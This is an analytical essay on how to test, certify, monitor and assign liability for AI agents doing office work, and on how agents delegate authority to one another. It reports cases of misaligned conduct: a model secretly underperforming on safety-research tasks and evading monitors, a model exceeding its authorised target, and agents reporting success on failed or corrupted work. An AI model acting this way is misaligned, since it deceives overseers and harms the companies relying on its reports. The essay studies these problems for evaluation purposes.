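A common exam would also make vendors' accuracy figures comparable. Two vendors may both advertise 98% accuracy even though only one counts a late payment as an error. The exam could save work too. If 50 companies each tested the same 30 invoice agents, they would run 1,500 tests, while a shared examiner would run only 30. The EQF similarly saves countries from comparing their national systems in pairs.

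Cost is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for common tasks. Checking 300 invoices at two minutes each takes ten hours. Preparing realistic cases would take longer, but 50 companies could easily share the expense of both. The objection is much stronger for rare or specialised work, where one company might have to pay for the whole exam, and for high-stakes tasks that need thousands of cases.

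Speed is a more serious problem. The AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while the deepest can take several weeks. If certification took six weeks and a developer replaced its model every 13 weeks, the newest version would be uncertified almost half the time. Companies could keep using the certified version until its successor passed, provided the developer still offered it, or they could supervise the new one more closely. Both options are inconvenient, but they reduce the risk of discovering a fault only after the agent has paid bills.

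The best argument against relying on an outside examiner is that the company knows its own work better. Its suppliers may use odd invoice layouts, and its staff know which mistakes are expensive. An agent that passes a general invoice exam could still fail on the company's own invoices, just as a good degree does not guarantee good work in a particular job. This justifies adding a local trial, but not dropping the outside exam, which can at least rule out agents that are bad at the task everywhere.

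The EQF suggests a way to divide the work. Universities examine their own students, and outsiders check how they do it. Similarly, a company could use its own invoices to test an agent, and an outside body could define what counts as an error, supply some hidden test cases and re-mark a sample of the results. This would be cheaper than a full outside exam and harder to manipulate than self-assessment.

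If the developer paid the outside body, the conflict of interest would return. Insurers may be better placed. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that liability insurers could require an independent evaluation before they cover an AI agent. An insurer might still accept a lenient examiner to win customers, but it would pay for some of the mistakes the examiner missed.

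## Does a test result hold once the agent is at work?

An exam is useful to an employer only if it helps predict how well the candidate will do the job. Examiners can usually assume that a person with one skill also has related ones, that the person who passed is the one who starts the job, and that ability changes slowly. These assumptions are less safe for AI agents, which may also succeed at a task and then fail at it later the same day. Companies can partly compensate by testing an agent far more than they could test any job applicant. Test results are most dependable for narrow tasks with checkable outcomes, as long as nobody changes the agent.

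### How well do tests predict people's performance?

Exams for people set a lower standard for predicting job performance than one might expect. Psychologists judge a selection method by its correlation with later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reexamined decades of research and concluded that the usual estimates for many methods were .10 to .20 too high.

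The error came from a statistical correction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired, whose test scores often vary less than those of all applicants. This makes a test look less predictive than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation between test scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that these adjustments were too large, particularly in studies that gave a new test to existing staff, whom the employer had chosen on some other basis.

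After the revision, the best predictor of job performance is the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions. Its correlation with performance is about .42, compared with about .31 for tests of cognitive ability. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, an article from SIOP, a professional society for psychologists, presents this as a challenge to 50 years of research. Years of education had a correlation of only .10 in an older, much-cited summary by Schmidt and Hunter from 1998. That figure compares people in similar jobs, so it does not show that medical school is unnecessary for surgeons.

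These correlations are easier to judge as the chance of picking the better of two random applicants. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the applicant with the better structured interview is the better worker about 64% of the time. The figure is 60% for ability tests and 53% for years of education, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some psychologists think the revised estimates are too low, but even the old estimate for ability tests, a correlation of .51, would give only 67%.

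Human abilities are also less closely correlated than the EQF's rows suggest. Sackett and colleagues cite correlations with cognitive ability of .48 for job knowledge and .38 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job. The average correlation between cognitive ability and personality is around .10. Personality probably affects whether someone is careful and asks for help, though it is not the same as responsibility and autonomy. A person's knowledge is therefore a moderate reason to expect skill, but a weak reason to expect good conduct.

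### Similar scores, different abilities

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared these and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the standard on any task.

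The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work satisfies, so 82% is still a fail. The requirements that models meet may also be the easier ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test from the month before, in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed those models too little output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. In a human researcher, the ability to run an experiment is closely related to the ability to notice that it has gone wrong, but here the agent had only the first.

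Epoch's results come from a few tasks at one organisation. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports 11 in the first round. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. Both rankings may be right, since Epoch's researchers and a law firm need different things from a model.

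Tests with similar aims can give very different impressions of what agents can do. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* The Remote Labor Index instead uses real freelance projects, and an agent passes if a paying client would accept its work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in all such benchmarks are fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that an agent could do a whole job.

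The differences can be just as large within ordinary office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policy and uses the company's software. It passes only if the records end up correct and it has changed nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% of its attempts at car insurance tasks.

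General ability still matters somewhat. Across the 14 models that Li and colleagues did not train further themselves, the published scores for retail and car insurance correlate at about .8, mostly because weak models are bad at both. Among the eight models that are best at retail, the correlation falls to about .5. This figure is rough because there are so few models, but a company is likely to be choosing from a similar group, where a good result in one kind of work is a much weaker predictor of results in another.

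### When the agent changes after the test

A change to an agent's model, instructions or tools can make an old test result misleading. Li and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and tools, so their results show what could happen if a company replaced only the model. These are the success rates for three successive OpenAI models, in per cent:

| Kind of work | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
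|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 76.3 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| Car insurance | 62.7 | 65.3 | 46.6 |
| Travel bookings | 68.1 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| IT support at a bank | 65.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| IT and HR support at a consultancy | 54.6 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| All tasks | 65.4 | 61.9 | 58.3 |

The newest model did worst overall. Most of the differences within a single kind of work could be chance, because each of those figures has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, but the fall of nearly 19 points in car insurance between Sol and Astra is too large to be chance. An insurer that upgraded because of Astra's better general scores would have made its agent worse at the job. Rewriting the instructions for the new model might recover some of the loss, but the insurer would then have to test the new instructions too.

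Upgrades can also help a great deal. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the next version of Fable gained 17 points and the next version of Astra gained none. Many users thought Astra had become harder to work with. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". User complaints are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but few benchmarks measure this problem.

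An agent's conduct can also change between versions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations of unsanctioned attacks, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The upgrade therefore seems to have made the model better at staying within limits only in some situations, and a company could easily have relied on a test that didn't match its own situation.

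Smaller changes matter too, though not always the ones an engineer would expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on customer service and general assistant tasks, renaming and reordering the data that the agents' tools returned and making some tools fail. Most models still performed well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, and how much varied considerably between models. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" should not get a different result. The study tested only some of the tool changes that a real office makes, so the finding that most models handle such changes well is less certain.

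### The same task, twenty times

Agents often give different results even when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues had every model attempt every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The open model Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent, completing 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. A vendor could demonstrate success on nearly any of these tasks by trying often enough.

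The average success rate can hide a difference that matters for autonomy:

| Model | Success over all attempts | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 | Average success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | About 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | About 21% |

The last column follows from the other two. Sol has the better average, but nearly two-thirds of its successes come on tasks that it sometimes gets wrong. Astra tends to either succeed every time on a task or fail most of the time. A company could let Astra work alone on the tasks it always gets right and give the rest to people, but it could do this with Sol on far fewer tasks. Even twenty successes in a row on a task are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

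The results for Sol and Astra also suggest that consistency can improve quickly. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and concluded that 24 months of rapid progress in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than Astra, so the slow improvement they describe may be ending.

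Estimates of an agent's inconsistency are themselves unstable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model's results varied between repeats on 18% of tasks and another's on 46%. Of 24 tasks solved at least once, only 12 were solved every time. But when the researchers tested one of the models in two separate rounds with the same configuration, its results varied on 25% of tasks in one round and 46% in the other. The second round used a subset of the first round's tasks, but the difference was larger than a random choice of tasks would explain.

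The best agents are already dependable on some narrow work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task was run three times, the model failed only two of the 60 runs on tasks it could solve. Programming tasks with clear tests may suit agents unusually well, but they are a large part of what companies use agents for.

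### Behaviour in tests

People make more effort in an exam than in everyday work, and examiners allow for this. With agents, it is harder to know whether they will do better in the test or at work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

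OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. An employer could have responded to a refusal by giving the task to someone else. The finding means that a low score may reflect something other than a lack of ability, and that a good score under one description of a task may not carry over to another. It concerns an unusual kind of work, though, so it is not a reason to expect an agent to do invoices badly on purpose.

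The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs that the model knows when it is being evaluated. This gives examiners less reason to trust a test the agent can recognise, though it does not prove that the model behaves differently at work.

### What more testing can fix

In defense of agent testing, no employer could examine a person this way. Li and colleagues' design required 10,140 attempts from each model. A human candidate would remember a case after the first attempt and would not agree to repeat it twenty times. A company can also give two agents identical cases, keep a copy of the agent that passed, and rerun the whole exam overnight after an upgrade.

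Repeating a test helps reveal inconsistent performance. If an agent fails a task one time in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while 20 attempts have about an 88% chance. Repetition is much less useful for rare failures, since 20 attempts have only an 18% chance of revealing a failure that happens one time in a hundred. It also adds little when an agent fails every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task in one category. One attempt at each task would have exposed most of that weakness, if the examiner had thought to include the category.

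Testing on identical cases also works well for checking new versions. The insurer in the earlier example would have found Astra's weakness before a customer did. An agent that nobody changes may even be steadier than a person, because it doesn't forget a procedure it hasn't used for a year. But its surroundings will still change, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests over time and setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work.

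Uneven ability is harder to deal with because an examiner has to guess where the weaknesses are, and obvious mistakes are becoming a poorer guide to them. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 still does much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason, so the gaps are harder to describe. Open-ended work also needs a person to grade it, which removes most of the advantage of being able to repeat a test easily. An AI grader would save time, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

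Companies can also monitor an agent continuously at work, which few employees would tolerate. This helps with problems that no test anticipated, provided that companies check the right thing. In about 80% of the failures in Li and colleagues' experiment, the agent did not recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and some agents carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the records incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success. Anyone reading only the agents' final messages would miss many of these failures. Checking the records would catch them, though perhaps only after the customer had lost money.

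For work without such records, monitoring depends more on judgement, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance on safety research. An agent's stated confidence is not yet a dependable substitute. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before. But on the general assistant tasks, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest had become worse. An agent whose confidence averages 80% may therefore be right about 80% of the time, yet be unable to identify the fifth of its work that a person should check.

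Testing an agent on the employer's own work avoids some of these difficulties. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The same model failed when they asked it to design a graphic in Epoch's style: its chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was clean and simple. A single permission for "making charts" would therefore have been too broad.

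## Can an AI agent take responsibility or supervise others?

An AI agent can complete tasks and make decisions, but it cannot answer for the results as a professional does. Nobody can sue it, strike it off a register or make it pay. Laws and contracts can make a person or company answerable instead, and a scale of autonomy levels would have to specify who is answerable at each level. An agent can supervise other agents, that is, it can assign and check their work, but testing each agent separately does not show how well the team will perform.

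### Three meanings of responsibility

In the EQF's third column, level 3 includes responsibility for completing tasks, and level 6 includes responsibility for decisions. In working life, responsibility also means having to answer for results by explaining what went wrong, accepting any blame and perhaps paying for the damage.

An invoice agent can already complete a payment and decide which of two similar orders a bill belongs to. If it sends €400 to a fraudster, it can write a clear explanation and a polite apology, but it has no money to replace the €400 and no career to lose.

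Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that today's AI systems cannot be morally responsible. In their view, a responsible person is a fitting target for praise or punishment, which requires that praise or punishment can affect them physically or mentally. Current systems lack this capacity. Lauwaert and Oimann do not rule out that later systems will have it, but it would not be enough to make them responsible, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

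Organisations rely on employees' responsibility more than their written rules suggest. Shajari points out that an employee who is allowed to do something may still hold back because of professional obligations or because they might lose their job. Organisations can rebuild some of these safeguards in software, for instance by requiring independent approval, but others have no simple equivalent because an agent doesn't respond to career incentives or penalties as a person does.

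A defender of agents could reply that punishment is mainly meant to prevent the next mistake, and that a developer can do this by repairing the software. Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar point. This is a good answer about prevention, but repairing the software doesn't recover the €400 the company lost.

The European Commission's 2008 guidance note says that ethical competence is important for developing autonomy and responsibility. The EQF has no separate column for it because the drafters considered it inseparable from knowledge, skills and competence. To be safe, an assessment of AI agents would need to test it explicitly. A responsible employee with ethical doubts about a task would raise them, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do in OpenAI's safety research.

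### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if an agent cannot answer for a mistake, perhaps nobody can. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This is fair because the operating manual tells the operator what to expect and so gives them control. But a machine that learns while in use can behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict.

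In one of the paper's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm the machines cause.

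For a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. An autonomy ladder has the same difficulty near the top, since a company promotes an agent so that its staff can stop checking everything.

Lauwaert and Oimann deny that a lack of control creates a responsibility gap. They compare the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment but knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a company that lets an agent pay bills on its own knows that some payments will be wrong. They concede that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

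Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss this as bad luck, and the parents are entitled to an explanation. Kiener calls the driver's duty to explain "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything right.

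Suppose a self-driving car crashes in fog. An engineer's software made the car speed up when the fog briefly seemed to clear, and the owner had fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both the engineer and the owner answerable, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed.

Matthias and Kiener disagree less than they seem to, because Matthias is mostly concerned with whether anyone should be blamed or held liable, and Kiener with who owes an explanation. After an accident, many people could owe an explanation even if nobody is to blame, though their explanations would do little for a victim who needs compensation.

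*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap, while Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some gaps are welcome.

The foreseeability argument against a responsibility gap is convincing in most cases for an agent promoted through autonomy levels. Suppose a manager promotes the invoice agent based on evidence that its error rate is below 1%. The manager can't later claim that a wrong payment was unforeseeable, because the promotion record already allowed for some errors. The argument is weaker if the agent does something entirely outside its task, such as emailing a supplier's contract to a competitor.

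### Who answers in law?

The law can assign responsibility for harm caused by AI before philosophers agree on whether AI itself can be responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that existing law treats AI like any other object that can cause harm, so a victim has to find a responsible person or company. Lawmakers can make this easier by specifying in advance who is responsible.

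The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who is responsible when a car drives itself. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so because an authorised feature is driving. That person does not commit an offence arising from the way the car drives. The protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for this runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it is not authorised. If nobody is in a position to control the car, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

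Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) uses the Act as a model for AI agents. The policy brief proposes five levels, based on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which tools the agent can use. Liability rests largely with the user at levels 1 and 2, starts to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and falls more heavily on them at level 5. Elsewhere the brief says users are expected to remain liable up to level 3, so it is unsettled where the shift begins.

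It also suggests that strict liability might suit level 5. Under strict liability, someone pays for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution, as a dog's owner may have to after a bite. This would deal with the financial side of Matthias's problem, because the victim would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

Interface's brief goes further than the Act by describing manufacturers or software developers as directly liable for driving offences. The Act's part on criminal liability relieves the user of liability but does not itself make the manufacturer guilty of the same offence. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the company that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation takes general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to pass the self-driving test. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a duty to keep the evidence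 of its competence up to date.

Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorisation scheme, and that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability. There was also little evidence of how well the Act works, because automated vehicles were not yet in use on British roads. Carrilho, in an overview updated in September 2026, reports that the government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027.

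Cars and AI agents also differ in who chooses their level of autonomy. The manufacturer and the state decide what a car may do alone, but a company usually decides this for its own invoice agent. If liability moved to the developer whenever the agent's autonomy rose, the company could reduce its own liability by giving the agent more autonomy. It would be better for the company to be liable for that decision, and the developer for defects and for its claims about the agent. This fits Interface's own principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to control how the agent operates.

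### Contracts, insurance and deposits

Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Patients keep their right to seek legal remedies from Doctronic, and the company agreed to protect the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing division from claims arising from its work.

Doctronic also has a malpractice insurance policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* (Salivio, 2026). The company says this aligns the AI's legal responsibility with a prescribing doctor's. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz was more accurate when he said "we will take the risk". The policy gives patients a better chance of compensation, but any responsibility belongs to the company and its insurer.

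The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will have the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide. The question becomes urgent when the software starts renewing prescriptions without a doctor approving them first. Liability insurance doesn't settle it, since it generally pays only when the insured party is liable.

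*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes another approach, in which agents deposit cryptocurrency as security for possible damages, and agents with a poor reputation have to deposit more. This would help with small losses, but the paper's own example of a trading agent that causes a market crash involves billions, far more than any likely deposit. Someone also has to supply the deposit, and losing it would punish the owner more than the software.

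Deposits make more sense when there is no owner to pursue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. It therefore suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. An ordinary employer can more simply stop any agent that no longer has a named owner.

### What each level would have to name

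A UK vehicle authorisation provides a useful pattern. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it must specify whether a feature needs a user-in-charge, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances it is meant for. A ladder for agents needs the same details, plus the person who answers for mistakes. For the invoice agent, this could look as follows:

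| Tier | Who can stop a wrong payment | Who answers for it inside the company | What else to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | The clerk who makes the payment | The clerk, for errors a careful check would find | How long a check should take |
| 2. Approval | The clerk who approves it | The clerk for such errors, and the manager for giving the clerk enough time | What the agent must show the clerk |
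| 3. Full check | Nobody in advance; the clerk can try to recover the money the next day | The manager who signed the promotion | Who contacts the bank, and how soon |
| 4. Sample check | Nobody, for most payments | The manager who signed the promotion | Which losses the company, developer or insurer covers |

At every tier, a supplier who is owed money would deal with the company and would not need to know which clerk or agent made the mistake.

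Two details of the UK Act are worth copying. A car's user gets a transition period before becoming responsible again. Likewise, a clerk should not take the blame for an invoice that the agent hands over a minute before the deadline. The Act also protects a user who could not reasonably have known that an authorisation had been withdrawn. The company should also protect a clerk who relied on the agent before anyone announced its demotion.

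### Agents that supervise agents

From level 4, the EQF expects people to supervise others' routine work. A human supervisor assigns the work, checks it and is responsible for it. An agent can assign and check work. ExxonMobil's supervising agent, for example, passes jobs to specialised agents. But a person or company still has to be responsible for the results.

Feng and colleagues' scale allows one AI agent to supervise another, because it defines a user as any person or AI that makes the initial request. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, the chatbot becomes that agent's user. The "approver" of a level 4 agent may therefore be another agent, so a hospital could not tell from the label alone whether a person approves anything.

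An AI supervisor can be better than a human at reading every request. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the automated check caught far more of them than the human testers did. This is the best evidence here for letting software supervise software, but recognising a dangerous command is easier than judging whether a colleague has done a complicated job well.

The need for checking grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a job passes through ten agents, each of which does its part correctly 99% of the time. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chance that the whole job is correct is

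0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. For the job to be correct 99% of the time, each agent would need to be right about 99.9% of the time. A checker after each hand-off can help a great deal, depending on how many errors it catches and assuming that somebody corrects them:

| Share of errors caught | Errors left at each step | Whole job correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 92.3% |
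| 80% | 0.2% | 98.0% |

A checker built on the same model as the worker may be closer to the 20% row, because it may miss the same errors. If the model misreads a supplier's date format when it prepares a payment, it will probably misread it again when checking. Tests with planted errors might not reveal this problem if the errors are too easy to spot. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason for caution. A company could instead use another developer's model as the checker, or a simple program that compares the amounts.

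Shared weaknesses do less harm among the ten workers. If they all fail on the same difficult 1% of jobs, the other 99% will still be correct, so it may be reasonable to use one model for the whole chain and a different one to check it.

### Tracing a mistake through a team

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which people and agents often treated an agent's owner as responsible, but the agents did not reliably act as if they were accountable to that owner. When agents triggered one another's behaviour, responsibility spread across owners, users and designers. The case studies do not show how common this is.

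Human organisations have the same problem. Lauwaert and Oimann describe the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to decide how much each was responsible for.

Better records would help. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certificates that record what authority a person has delegated to an agent, followed by an analysis of the recorded actions to find out what caused a harm. Auditing the event rather than the system could be valuable in a chain of ten agents, where each agent's own log might look reasonable.

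*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique, logical end, and that judgements will depend on several independent assessments. A good record might show that the fourth agent changed an amount, but people could still disagree about whether the fifth should have noticed. It is easier to name one person in advance to answer for the whole chain, and to use the records to decide what to repair and which developer should share the cost.

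### Does certifying each agent certify the team?

There is a reasonable mathematical argument that limiting each agent's error rate also limits the team's, up to a point. If each of ten agents makes an error in at most 1% of jobs, the team makes an error in at most 10%, however the errors are related. A company could therefore set an error limit for the team and give each agent a share of it.

This works only if each certificate still applies inside the team. An invoice agent tested on suppliers' original documents may be much less reliable when it receives another agent's summary of them. Agents can also interact badly even if each behaves as certified. Feng and colleagues expect a team of only level 1 agents to wait for instructions. A team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit. They predict that a mixture of levels, or many level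 2 agents, is more likely to be useful, but they have not tested this.

It is better to test the team as a whole than to certify each agent separately. With ten agents, 300 complete jobs require the same 3,000 pieces of work as 300 separate tests of each agent. If all the jobs are correct, they support a team error rate below about 1%, whereas ten individual certificates for error rates below 1% guarantee only a team rate below 10%. Combining the original results of the individual tests could give a better figure, but only by assuming that each agent works as well with other agents' output as with the test material. Individual certificates are still useful for choosing agents and for finding the weak one when a team fails.

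### Passing on autonomy

A supervising agent should not be able to grant another agent more autonomy than it has itself. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval for every payment could create a helper that needs none.

Shajari's work offers a precise way to state this rule. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on an agent's authority, and one set of permissions falls within another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. An agent that can pay up to €500 without approval could then give a helper a €200 limit, but not a €5,000 limit with human approval, because the higher limit is more permissive even though the approval requirement is stricter.

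The rule also has to cover the team's total, so the team needs to share one budget. If an agent with a weekly budget of €5,000 creates ten helpers and gives them €5,000 each, every helper is within the original limit, but together they can spend €50,000 a week.

The best objection is that it is often useful to delegate to someone with more authority. A hospital receptionist cannot prescribe drugs but can send a patient to a doctor who can. Similarly, a scheduling agent might ask a payment agent to pay a bill that the scheduling agent could not pay itself. This is acceptable if the payment agent received its authority from the company and checks the request itself. It becomes dangerous if the payment agent treats the request as proof that somebody has approved the bill.
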